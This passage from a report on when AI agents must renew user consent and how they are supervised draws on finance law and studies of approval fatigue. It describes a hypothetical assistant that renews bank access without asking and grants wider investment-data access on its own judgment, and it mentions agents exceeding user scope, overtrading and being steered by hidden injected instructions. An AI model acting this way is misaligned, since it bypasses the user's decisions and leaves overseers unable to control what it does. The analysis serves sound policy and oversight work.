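A flexible review schedule saves effort on clients whose lives rarely change, but the firm has to guess who those clients are, and the review is partly meant to find out. A fixed date triggers a review even when nobody has noticed a change.

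### Access that expires

Some open banking rules require new consent by a certain date. In open banking, a customer lets an outside app, such as a budgeting app, read data from a bank account. Under a 2024 rule of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the app can collect data for at most one year after the customer's latest authorization. Without a new authorization, the app must stop collecting data, and it can keep using the old data only where that is still reasonably necessary for the service the customer requested.

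American customers can't count on the one-year limit yet, and it's unclear whether it will survive. A federal court barred the CFPB from enforcing its open-banking rule in October 2025 while the agency reconsidered it. By early August 2026, the Trump administration was reviewing a replacement proposal (Berry, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*, 2026). Much of the dispute is over whether banks can charge for access to data. The CFPB plans to lift the rule's ban on these fees (PYMNTS, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, 2026), and experts expect either banks or financial technology firms to sue over them (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

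The UK uses a shorter period. Customers once had to log in again at each bank every 90 days to keep an app connected. In 2021 British regulators decided to replace these logins with a confirmation in the app, still every 90 days. Someone with accounts at four banks could then confirm once instead of logging in four times, but the app still had to stop accessing the accounts if the customer didn't confirm.

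Ending access when the user doesn't renew consent has little consequence in these cases, because a disconnected budgeting app still shows old balances. But an agent that pays the user's rent could do real harm if it stopped only because a year had passed since the user consented.

### A fall of 10 percent

In the EU, a firm that manages a client's portfolio must also inform the client when the portfolio has fallen 10 percent from its value at the start of the reporting period, and again at each further multiple of 10 percent (ESMA, 2016). In an example from ESMA (2017), the firm must notify the client of a portfolio that starts at 100,000 euros when it falls to 90,000, 80,000 and 70,000 euros. ESMA (2017) later confirmed that the firm and client can't agree on a higher threshold.

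The firm only has to notify the client of the fall. It can continue trading while the client reads the message, and it doesn't need a reply. The notice is also weak evidence about suitability, because a 10 percent fall may be well within the risk that the client accepted.

The starting value resets with each reporting period, so a large loss spread over several periods may not trigger a notice. Firms generally report at least every three months, according to the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM. A portfolio that lost 9 percent in each of four quarters would fall from 100,000 to about 68,600 euros in a year without triggering a notice.

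British regulators relaxed enforcement of the 10% depreciation rule at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the FCA's *10% depreciation notifications*, a firm serving ordinary clients still had to send at least one notice in the reporting period, but could then warn clients that they might not hear about further falls. The British version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* records that the UK abolished the rule for most firms on January 18, 2023. The FCA's *The MiFID Organisational Regulation* (2025) removed it for a remaining group of exempt firms on October 23, 2025. All three respondents to that proposal supported it.

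Before the rule was abolished, the government planned to consult on its future. In a memorandum to Parliament at that stage, on an instrument amending the rule, the government reported that professional clients did not find repeated notices useful and would prefer to agree on reporting with their firms, according to King's *Government looks to abolish 10% drop notification*. That feedback would be a weak reason to stop sending notices to ordinary clients, who are less likely to watch their portfolios or negotiate over reports. A better argument for stopping them is that nearly every client gets the notice at once when markets crash, and some may sell at the bottom.

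### A new firm or a changed service

American law comes closest to requiring fresh consent when a client's investment adviser changes. Under the Investment Advisers Act, an advisory contract must bar the adviser from assigning it to someone else without the client's consent. Selling a controlling stake in the advisory firm can also count as an assignment, even if the client's account stays where it is, because the buyer may have different judgment or interests from the firm the client chose. But firms often write to clients and treat silence as consent, which SEC staff accepted in letters in the 1980s.

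A firm that keeps its clients but changes its software doesn't trigger this rule. Betterment, a robo-adviser, offered tax-loss harvesting, which clients had to switch on. By January 2023, they had done so for more than 275,000 accounts. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), which Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings, the software at first checked each account for losses every trading day. In January 2016, because of constraints on its trading volume, Betterment split clients into two groups and checked each group's accounts on alternate days.

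Betterment did not analyze how the change might affect clients, and did not tell them about it. Some of its marketing described daily checks until 2019. Whenever the software made a trade, clients also received an email saying that the service worked for them "every day." The change cost about 25,000 clients roughly $1.9 million in possible tax benefits, an average of about $76 each.

Two coding errors were far more expensive per account. They turned the service off in about 760 accounts whose owners had turned it on, and at least 700 of those accounts lost a total of about $1.1 million. One error lasted nearly three years. Betterment discovered one error after a client inquired and the other after an outside adviser did. Undisclosed restrictions on clients who combined two portfolio strategies cost about $1 million more.

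Betterment's contract let it change the terms without advance notice and told clients to check the website periodically for changes. In July 2018 it added a clause saying it did not guarantee how often it would harvest losses. Betterment did not tell existing clients about the clause, although it weakened a promise they had relied on when they turned the service on.

Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, which went into a fund for affected clients. Betterment (2023) noted that the problems involved less than 1 percent of all the losses it had harvested. That figure suggests the harm was small across clients as a whole, but it doesn't lessen the harm to someone whose account went unchecked for years.

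The SEC found that Betterment breached its fiduciary duty by changing the contract without notice, but not that it needed each client's consent before checking accounts less often. Notice would probably have been enough, since a client who disliked the change could have turned the service off or left. But a firm can give notice only if someone there realizes that a change in the code matters to clients. In July 2017 Betterment began requiring its compliance staff to consider whether software changes made its disclosures inaccurate, yet the claims about daily checks stayed up for almost two more years.

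Betterment also could not show the SEC which clients had enabled the service from March 2016 to October 2017. AI providers could easily have the same problem. If a provider doesn't store the instruction, settings and agent version that the user agreed to, nobody can later tell how far the agent has moved from them.

### When silence counts as agreement

Under negative consent, a firm treats silence after a notice as agreement. FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts allows this only for moving customers in bulk between money market funds. These funds hold short-term debt, and customers use them much like cash. The exchange must take place at net asset value, so customers' new shares are worth as much as their old ones.

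The firm can treat a customer's silence as agreement only when funds merge or change hands, when the firm changes the company that clears its trades, or when the funds are in sweep accounts, which hold customers' idle cash. It must first mail a letter that includes a table comparing the nature and amount of each fund's fees, a comparison of the funds' investment objectives, and a prospectus for the new fund. It must then wait at least 30 days after mailing the letter.

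These conditions make silence acceptable mainly by limiting what a silent customer can lose. The new fund closely resembles the old one, and the fee table shows the difference most likely to matter. The letter describes one exchange and gives the firm no wider discretion afterward. If the old fund is about to disappear in a merger, the customer may not be able to keep money in it, so the firm needs a default for people who don't reply.

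SoFi Wealth's 2019 switch of client investments into its parent company's funds would not have met these conditions. Even if SoFi had given clients 30 days' notice by letter, their silence would have been a poor basis for the switch, because the sales left clients owing tax that a later objection couldn't undo.

Negative consent, which treats silence as agreement, has an extra weakness when an AI agent manages the user's mail: the agent may file the notice as routine, so the user never sees it. If the notice concerns the agent itself, the provider should show it on a screen the user must get past to continue. The provider should also check that the user has opened the app since the notice went out, because 30 days of silence from someone who was in the hospital is not evidence of agreement.

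### Triggers for AI agents

No general law specifies when the provider of a shopping or email agent must seek fresh consent. The following rules are adapted from finance but are stricter wherever a change would give the agent more power.

| Change | What the provider should do | If the user stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Give notice, with examples of decisions that would differ | Switch after 30 days, within the old limits |
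| New tool | Ask before the agent first uses it | Carry on without the tool |
| New provider | Ask before transferring the authority and stored data | Wind down the agent's work |
| Larger budget | Ask before raising it | Keep the old budget |
| New kind of action | Ask before the first one | Don't take it |
| Long inactivity | Ask whether the instruction still stands | Pause new actions |

The rule for new models is the most debatable. A new model can change every decision the agent makes, which is a reason to require the user's active consent each time. But providers replace models often, and the differences may be as small as those between two money market funds. Comparing the two models' choices on the user's past decisions would serve the same purpose as FINRA's fee table. If the new model would buy an $1,800 rail pass where the old one would have asked first, the provider should treat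 that as a new kind of action and ask for consent. If the new model is needed to fix a security flaw, the provider can't wait 30 days, so it should switch at once and tell the user promptly.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed such problems. One open research question it lists is what evidence should justify recertifying an agent, and how oversight should change when a developer updates the agent or connects it to new tools. An agent's past decisions can't show how it will use a tool it has never had.

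New tools need a separate trigger for fresh consent because they can expand what an old instruction permits without changing its words, as when Robinhood added options trading. Customers couldn't tell from a general announcement which of their instructions the change affected. The request for consent should name the instruction, as in "Should your overnight agent also be able to trade options?"

Transferring an agent to a new provider raises the same concern as assigning an advisory contract, but it is more serious because the buyer would acquire the agent's notes on the user's health, friends and spending as well as the authority to act. The user's silence is therefore a poor basis for the transfer, even though American advisers have long treated clients' silence as consent. The old provider should finish essential work, such as a rent payment due that week, and then stop.

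A budget trigger should measure increases from the last amount the user approved. Under the EU's 10 percent rule, the starting point resets each quarter. If a budget's starting point similarly reset after each small increase, an agent could raise a $300 monthly budget by 9 percent a month and roughly double it in eight months without reaching a 10 percent threshold. The agent could still warn the user as spending approaches the limit, but it should not treat that warning as permission to spend more.

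Inactivity is harder to define, because an agent may stay active when its user doesn't. If an agent buys groceries every week but the user hasn't opened the app for six months, the agent should ask whether to continue. Some instructions are also meant to go unused for a long time. A user might tell an agent to buy $5,000 of an index fund if the market ever falls 40 percent, and expect to wait years. Finance handles a smaller version of this problem by letting a broker's discretion over price and timing expire at the end of the day unless the customer signs an instruction that extends it. Similarly, an agent could ask the user for an end date at the start, and apply the inactivity rule only if the user doesn't set one.

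### A proposed protocol

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes building some of these triggers into the messages that agents exchange. Under its protocol, an agent that offers a service publishes its terms in machine-readable form. An agent that calls the service records how it understands each clause and whether it accepts that clause, then logs its reasons before each action.

The protocol defines three triggers for renewed consent. When the service publishes new terms, the calling agent has to compare them with the old ones and consent again. When the calling agent's own capabilities change, it has to reconsider every clause. When the person behind it changes, it has to start over with a new consent. A service can choose how strict to be. Kadaboina suggests that a financial service might require new consent after a change on either side, and a low-stakes service only after a change to its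 own terms.

The capability trigger is the most original. The agent computes a fingerprint from its model's identifier, its list of tools and its reasoning settings, which include the developer's standing instructions. If any of these changes, so does the fingerprint, and the protocol blocks further use of the service until the agent consents again. Kadaboina reasons that the model that understood and accepted the terms may no longer be the one that acts.

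Kadaboina checked the design with software that explored every sequence of events within small limits, including three changes of terms and two changes of capability, and the required properties held in every sequence. A demonstration with two agents also worked. These tests show that the design is consistent, but not that companies would report changes honestly.

When a trigger fires, the agent consents again on the user's behalf without asking the user, and only to another service's terms. The service can't verify the fingerprint because the calling agent reports its own. Even an accurately reported fingerprint could miss a change if the provider altered a model but kept its identifier, while a trivial edit to the settings would trigger fresh consent.

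The fingerprint could still be useful if the provider stored it with the user's grant and checked it whenever the agent changed. If the fingerprint differed, the provider would look for changes that matter to the user and ask only about those. Kadaboina gives a good reason not to ask about every change. Users of an earlier system that Kadaboina built for a consumer technology company had to accept each new version of the terms before continuing, and they spent a median of under four seconds on the screen.

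### The assistant that renews access on its own

Expiry dates on consent work only if a person answers the renewal request. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), which sets technical standards for sharing financial data in North America, gives a hypothetical example in *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) of how an AI assistant could defeat them. A customer asks an assistant to connect a bank account to a financial app and "keep it connected." After twelve months the bank asks for a new authorization, and the assistant gives it without consulting the customer. Six months later the app requests access to the customer's investment accounts for a new feature, and the assistant approves the request because it decides that this fits the customer's goals. Three years after the original instruction, no one has consulted the customer again.

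The renewals and the wider access need separate treatment. "Keep it connected" plainly suggests that the customer wants the assistant to renew the connection, so under agency law a human assistant would probably have had authority to renew it, at least at first. But the instruction doesn't mention investment accounts. A human assistant could easily have asked the customer about them, and would have had trouble showing that a reasonable person would have approved the request for wider access without asking.

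But even an authorized renewal defeats the purpose of the expiry date. A yearly limit gives the customer a chance to reconsider, and that chance is lost if the assistant always answers for them. The problem is worse if the app's own company runs the assistant, which FDX treats as one possible arrangement, because the company would then both request and approve further access to the customer's data.

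FDX lists several remedies that the industry is discussing, and each would change the example in a different way.

Digitally signed consent would give the bank a tamper-evident record of what the customer approved. If the record named only the checking account, the bank could refuse the request for investment data. But the renewals could continue, because a signed instruction to "keep it connected" has no end date.

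Step-up authentication means asking for stronger proof of identity, such as a fingerprint, before a risky action. It would involve the customer again at month 18 if the bank considered access to investment data risky. Jenkins and colleagues similarly suggest requiring authentication instead of a yes-or-no prompt for highly sensitive decisions. Step-up authentication also would not affect the yearly renewals if the bank considered them routine.

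A time-bounded delegation window would end the assistant's authority to renew on a set date. With a two-year window, the assistant could renew the connection at month 12, but the customer would have to decide at month 24. The window wouldn't stop the assistant from approving the investment data at month 18, when it would still be open.

The best solution combines the last two. The assistant could renew unchanged access within the window, but only the customer could extend the window or approve access to more data. In the example, the customer would be asked about the investment accounts at month 18 and the connection at month 24. Two questions in three years would be a small burden, but a customer with dozens of connections would need to review them together, much as British customers can confirm several bank connections at once.

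The customer would have to complete the check through something the assistant can't operate, because an assistant with the customer's password could otherwise complete it itself, and the bank might not be able to tell the difference. FDX warns that if the official channels are too rigid for agents, developers may bypass them by having agents log in with customers' passwords. A bank that wants customers to make the important decisions themselves therefore has a reason to keep minor renewals easy.

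## How often to ask the user

Rules on fresh consent set a minimum for how often a firm or agent must ask the user, and it can always ask more often. However, a mathematical model of robo-advice shows how extra questions can make its picture of what the user wants less accurate.

### A robo-adviser that can ask too often

*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models a robo-adviser that has to choose how often to ask a client about risk. The client's risk aversion, a number that is higher for more cautious people, changes with age, the state of the economy and personal events such as a change in income. The robo-adviser can account for age and the economy without asking, but it learns about personal changes only by asking, so its information becomes outdated between questions.

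But recent market moves distort the client's answers. After a good run, clients feel bold and report less risk aversion than they have, and after a bad one they report more. In the model, the client reports their true risk aversion multiplied by e^(−βz), where z is the average monthly amount by which market returns have exceeded expectations since the last question, and β is the strength of the client's reaction. With β = 4, if returns exceed expectations by 3 percentage points a month, the client reports a figure about 11 percent too low. If returns fall short by the same amount, the figure is about 13 percent too high.

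Waiting longer reduces this distortion because good and bad months tend to cancel out. The average monthly return over six months varies less than the return for a single month.

Capponi and colleagues measure how well the portfolio fits the client as follows:

R(φ, β) = E[(1/N) × Σ |(1/γₙ − 1/γₙᶜ) ÷ (1/γₙᶜ)|]

The client answers every φ months and invests for N months. In month n, γₙᶜ is the client's actual risk aversion and γₙ is the robo-adviser's estimate. The sum covers all N months, and E is the average over everything that might happen to the market and the client. Risk tolerance is 1/γ, so R is the average percentage error in the robo-adviser's estimate of the client's risk tolerance. If actual risk aversion is 4 and the estimate is 5, the actual tolerance is 0.25, the estimated tolerance is 0.20 and the error is 20 percent. The best share of stocks is roughly proportional to risk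 tolerance, so with this error a client who should hold 60 percent in stocks would hold about 48 percent.

Using a close approximation to R, Capponi and colleagues prove that there is a single best interval between questions. If the client doesn't react to the market, the robo-adviser should ask every month. If personal events never change the client's preferences, it should ask only once, at the start. When both effects are present, the best interval lengthens as the client's bias or the market's volatility increases. It shortens as personal changes become more frequent or larger, and can fall to a month if preferences change fast enough.

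The paper's sample values are a 5 percent monthly chance of a personal change, annual market volatility of 20 percent and a β of 4. A personal change could easily halve the client's risk aversion or raise it by half. With these values, the approximate formula gives an average error of 18 percent with monthly questions, 12 percent with questions every four months (the best interval) and 18 percent with yearly questions. Doubling β lengthens the best interval to seven months, while doubling the chance of a personal change shortens it to three.

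Capponi and colleagues support their result with the example of Wealthfront, a robo-adviser. They report that its software limited clients to one change of risk score a month, and that the company encouraged anyone who attempted more than three changes in a year to try another investment manager. Wealthfront was discouraging frequent changes by clients, though, not limiting how often it asked them questions. A client who has just lost a job shouldn't have to wait for the next scheduled question to report it.

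The result also assumes evenly spaced questions. Capponi and colleagues expect more distortion if market events prompt the questions, because clients are most exuberant or pessimistic just after extreme returns. A firm that used the EU's 10 percent loss notice to ask clients about their risk tolerance would therefore ask at a bad time.

Liang, Strub and Wang (2023), in *Predictable Forward Performance Processes*, also find that a robo-adviser should ask less often in volatile markets, but for a different reason. Their schedule keeps the actual portfolio close to an ideal one. In volatile markets both hold less in stocks, so the two portfolios differ less. In a related model of an expert who updates a trading system, the interval between consultations lengthens as the cost of each one rises. Capponi and colleagues do not account for the client's time, so their best interval is probably too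 short for a busy client.

A simpler formula, which is only an illustration and not the one in the paper, shows the same trade-off:

error = aT + b/T

The error is aT + b/T, where T is the number of months between questions, a is how fast information goes stale, and b is how strongly the answers are distorted. The error is smallest at T = √(b/a). With a = 1 and b = 36, the error is 37 at one month, 12 at six months and 25.5 at twenty-four. The curve is fairly flat near the best interval, with an error of only 15 at three or twelve months, so a firm can do reasonably well with rough estimates of a and b.

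### What users do with approval requests

AI agents, by contrast, mostly ask permission to take a particular action. Most of the evidence on how people respond to these requests comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

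A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers' own files weren't at risk, so people may be more careful in real work. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

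Experienced users seem to rely less on approving an agent's actions in advance and more on watching it and stepping in. New users use full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of Anthropic's summary of an earlier study. The share passes 40 percent among users with 750 or more sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the study. The interruption rate also rises with experience, from 5 percent to about 9 percent.

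Growing trust may not fully explain this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text copied in The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may just be changing a setting to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. And stepping in works only when harm unfolds slowly enough to stop, so it can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

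In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and answer more approval requests.

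Some people give permanent approval only to get rid of the question. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which had only 16 participants, 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and three said they read requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users faced hundreds of requests per session.

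Less evidence exists about people who don't work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on the ten that an automated reviewer referred to them. A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

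The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so it left most decisions until later. Its members answered about 11 requests each but stopped only 40 percent of the excessive actions, while members of the group that decided on everything answered 18 each and stopped 60 percent. Users in the third group had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Fewer requests therefore don't necessarily produce more careful answers. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and people who have just set a rule to "ask" may feel protected and relax. Yan also put some later recruits only in the third group, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

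The content of a request matters as well as the number of requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send a file to the right auditor, but it has already copied raw invoice data into that file.

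With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55 percent of the forbidden actions. They approved 24 percent when the prompt quoted the user's original restriction and described the combined effect of the agent's steps. With a full log of the steps, they approved about a third, but the study was too small to show that the description worked better than the log. The prompt with the description raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. At 33 seconds each, approving the 200 tool uses that a Robinhood customer's agent makes in a day would take almost two hours.

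### Where the model stops applying

The robo-adviser in Capponi and colleagues' model invests correctly given what it believes about the client, so it goes wrong only when the client's answers are biased or out of date. AI agents can also misread instructions or choose the wrong file, and an attacker can manipulate them by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. A request for approval therefore serves as a check on the agent, even when the user's general preferences are not in doubt.

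Such a check can be worthwhile even if the user almost never refuses. Suppose one action in 1,000 would cost the user $5,000 and the user should approve the rest. If the user catches 13.6 percent of the harmful actions, the same share as Anthropic's testers, each request saves an average of 68 cents. If answering takes 20 seconds and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, each request costs about 17 cents. If a harmful action would cost only $500, each request would save about 7 cents, less than the user's time is worth.

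Fatigue reduces these savings. If the user's detection rate drops to 5 percent, a request in the $5,000 example saves only 25 cents. A provider that adds many trivial requests can therefore make the important ones much less valuable. Gomes and McPeak make the same point for Cursor, a coding tool company, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*: people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

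*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when a user should check the work of an agent that makes mistakes. In the model, each step in a task has some chance of going wrong, and one wrong step spoils everything after it. A user who finds an error at a checkpoint has to go back to the last verified step, find the first mistake, correct it and wait while the agent redoes the rest. The model places checkpoints to minimize the total time the task takes.

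If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, a 10-step task has a 60 percent chance of finishing without an error, but a 30-step task has only a 21 percent chance. Checking only at the end therefore wastes more time as tasks get longer. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, 81 percent preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks with intermediate checks took about 13.5 percent less time. In this model, more frequent checks take time, but they don't make the information worse, as questions about risk do after a market swing.

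The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. That assumption works for editing an image, but not for sending a private letter, which the agent can't take back. Attacks also differ from random errors, because an attacker who knows where the checkpoints are can target the steps between them. As agents become more reliable, checks will save less time on ordinary mistakes, but they could still be worthwhile for rare and severe ones.

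### Choosing when to ask

Scheduled check-ins are best suited to questions about preferences. An agent could ask every few months whether "keep my travel costs down" still describes what the user wants, preferably not the day after an expensive trip. But scheduled check-ins are almost useless for checking actions, since an agent that asks on January 1 could send a harmful email on January 2.

An agent that asks according to the stakes directs the user's attention to the decisions with the largest possible loss. With a limit of $100, the travel agent could buy $40 train tickets freely but would have to ask about the $1,800 annual pass. The limit should apply to a running total, because an agent could otherwise make twenty $90 purchases without asking. Stakes are harder to measure when no money is involved. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software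 practitioners and surveyed 115. The respondents were more comfortable with low-risk, limited access, and set firmer limits on sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. A provider could treat those categories as high-stakes without assigning them a dollar value.

If an action can be reversed, a mistake can often wait until the user notices it. Anthropic's automated check in Claude Code targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. But an action is reversible in practice only if the user finds out in time and can undo it cheaply. A refundable ticket becomes non-refundable at the deadline, and an investor who buys back a stock sold by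 mistake may pay a higher price and owe tax on the sale. Reversibility is also best considered together with the stakes, since a user doesn't need to approve a purchase as small as a cup of coffee just because it is non-refundable.

An agent can also ask when it is unsure, which is useful when instructions are ambiguous. On complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. But an agent that is confidently wrong, or that an attacker has deceived, may see no reason to ask.

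Yan tested a model that sorted tools into categories such as spending and deleting, then simulated rules that each blocked one category. The model let through 14 percent of the tools that each rule should have stopped. Sending its low-confidence decisions to the user cut this only to 11 percent, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4 to 7 percent. An agent therefore has good reason to ask an extra question when it is unsure, but it shouldn't rely on its confidence to skip one that the stakes would otherwise require.

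Whichever trigger it uses, a provider can ask less often by distinguishing choices within the user's grant from changes to the grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) suggests grouping related operations into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The user would then mainly answer questions about wider permissions and unclear cases. Anthropic's figures give some support for asking about whole plans, since users reject plans far more often than single actions. Some of those rejections may only be requests for a better plan, but they at least suggest that users read the plans.

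Reusing an approval under its original conditions is different from inferring a broader approval. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a user has approved fifty non-refundable hotel bookings, spending a few seconds on each, the agent has learned little about whether the user wants them and shouldn't treat the approvals as permission to stop asking.

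## Who watches the agent after consent is given

Users who approve nearly every request supervise their agents poorly. Once a client gives a broker discretion, brokerage rules require the firm to supervise the broker, however carefully the client reads the statements.

People usually delegate trading because they don't want to follow the market, so they are badly placed to notice problems, and their statements arrive only after the trades. Each client also sees only one account, so if a broker buys the same dubious stock for 40 clients, the firm can see the pattern but a client can't. The firm also shares in the broker's commissions, which would give it a reason to ignore such trades if the rules allowed it.

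### Approving orders and reviewing accounts

Under FINRA Rule 3260(c), a firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing. It must also review every discretionary account "at frequent intervals" to detect and prevent trading that is excessive in size or frequency. The firm can designate one person to do both.

A manager who approves orders one at a time might notice that a broker has put a retired client's savings into a speculative biotech company. Because the rule covers orders that the broker has already entered, the manager may be too late to stop that purchase but can stop the next one. Reviewing the whole account reveals patterns across orders, such as fifty purchases of sound companies that might each deserve approval but together add up to a ruinous year of trading.

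The rule does not define "promptly" or "frequent". This matters little for a human broker, who can place only so many orders, but it matters more for software, which can place far more. If agents placed 100,000 orders a day and a manager spent 30 seconds on each, approving them would take about 833 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 104 managers. Few of those managers would read carefully all day. Account review is much easier to scale, because a computer can calculate the same few figures for every account each night.

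### Measuring excessive trading

Churning is excessive trading by a broker to earn commissions from a client's account. To prove that it was fraud, a client generally has to show that the broker controlled the account, traded too much for the client's objectives, and either meant to defraud the client or recklessly disregarded the client's interests. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell pointed out on LexBlog in July 2026 that fraud is harder to analyze when software made the decision and no individual formed the intent. Rule 3260's ban on excessive transactions does not mention intent, so it would be easier to apply to an algorithm.

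Supervisors usually start with two ratios. Turnover is the value of a year's purchases divided by the account's average equity, which is what the account is worth after subtracting any borrowing. The cost-to-equity ratio divides the year's trading costs by the same average. Suppose a broker buys $300,000 of stock in a year for an account with average equity of $50,000, and commissions and other costs come to $10,000:

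turnover = $300,000 ÷ $50,000 = 6

cost-to-equity ratio = $10,000 ÷ $50,000 = 20%

On average, the broker replaced the whole portfolio every two months, and the investments had to gain 20 percent before the client made any money. American regulators commonly treat a turnover of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20 percent as a sign of excessive trading, but neither number is a fixed limit. A turnover of 3 could be too much for a cautious retiree, while a day trader might choose 50.

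The ratios are useful because nobody has to judge the individual trades. A broker can usually justify one purchase, but will struggle to explain why a client needed the whole portfolio replaced six times in a year.

Commission-free trading makes the cost ratio less informative. Suppose an agent has a $2,000 account and buys and sells $200 of stock ten times a day. Over 252 trading days, its purchases come to $504,000, a turnover of 252. If the firm counts only its commissions, the cost ratio is zero. But each round trip also costs the customer the spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices. If the spread is 0.05 percent, the customer loses $252 a year, or 12.6 percent of the account. A firm that used the ratio for agents would have to count spreads. It would also have to check often, because this account reaches a turnover of 6 on its sixth trading day.

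An agent can trade too much even if it earns no commission. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that in recent public contests where leading AI models traded real money, most lost money and overtraded. The models also made very different decisions from the same instructions. Contests may encourage boldness, so ordinary customers' agents could trade more cautiously.

Robinhood's totals suggest fairly heavy trading, though. Finder reports that about 200,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and generated more than $1.6 billion in trading volume. If half of that was purchases and the accounts held $250 million on average, roughly the balance Robinhood reported in October, turnover would be 3.2 times the average balance in about five months, or 7.7 times a year. This estimate is crude. Balances were probably smaller in the summer, which would make the true rate higher,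 but new customers' first purchases also count toward turnover, and options can inflate volume. Many of these customers were experimenting and may have wanted to trade a lot.

Both ratios miss harm that involves little trading. An agent that puts $3,000 of a $5,000 account into one company over a year, $100 at a time, has a turnover of 0.6. Schwab's robo-advice clients lost returns because part of their money sat in cash, which produces no turnover. A firm can also harm clients by charging an annual fee and doing almost nothing, a practice known as reverse churning.

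### From trades to algorithms

Robo-advisers made it less useful to supervise one trade at a time. When one program trades for 100,000 accounts, a fault can affect all of them, and a manager who approves orders individually may never notice it. FINRA's 2016 *Report on Digital Investment Advice* describes good practice for supervising the algorithm itself. Before using an algorithm, a firm should check that the method and assumptions suit the task, understand the input data, and test whether the output matches its expectations. Afterward, the firm should keep testing the output, check that the model still works when markets change, and identify the people responsible for supervising it. The report did not create new legal requirements.

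Investment advisers have a binding but general duty to supervise. Since 2004, an SEC rule has required every registered adviser to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act, to review them at least once a year, and to appoint a chief compliance officer. The rule does not mention algorithms, but the SEC staff's 2017 guidance suggested that a robo-adviser's policies cover the firm's own testing of its code and its oversight of any outside company that develops, owns or manages that code.

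In November 2021, SEC examiners published their findings on advisers that gave advice electronically. Nearly all the firms they examined had received a deficiency letter, which lists problems for the firm to correct. The most common problems concerned compliance programs, portfolio management and marketing. Some firms lacked adequate procedures for checking that their algorithms performed as intended, and some did not test whether their platforms' advice matched clients' objectives. Examiners generally don't choose firms at random, so these findings can't show how common such failures were across the industry.

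Betterment's two coding errors show why a firm has to test the algorithm as well as review its trades. Both errors stopped the software from making trades it should have made, so a manager who approved every trade would have missed them.

A language model has no written decision rules to test its actions against, so its supervisor has to look at what information it had and what it did, then judge whether that was reasonable. This makes good records much more important.

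### What FINRA has said about AI agents

FINRA (2025) added a chapter on generative AI, *GenAI*, to its 2026 annual oversight report, which tells brokerage firms about risks and practices that FINRA has observed. *GenAI* warns that agents may exceed "the user's actual or intended scope and authority", act without human approval, or take so many steps that it is hard to trace how they reached a result.

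The chapter suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to involve a human, and how to track and restrict the agent's decisions. For generative AI more broadly, it suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model was in use. Firms don't have to adopt any of these practices, but they do have to comply with Rule 3110, which requires a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to the firm's business. FINRA states that its rules apply to AI just as they do to other technology. A firm that kept no logs and then lost track of what its agent had done would therefore have trouble showing that its supervisory system was reasonable.

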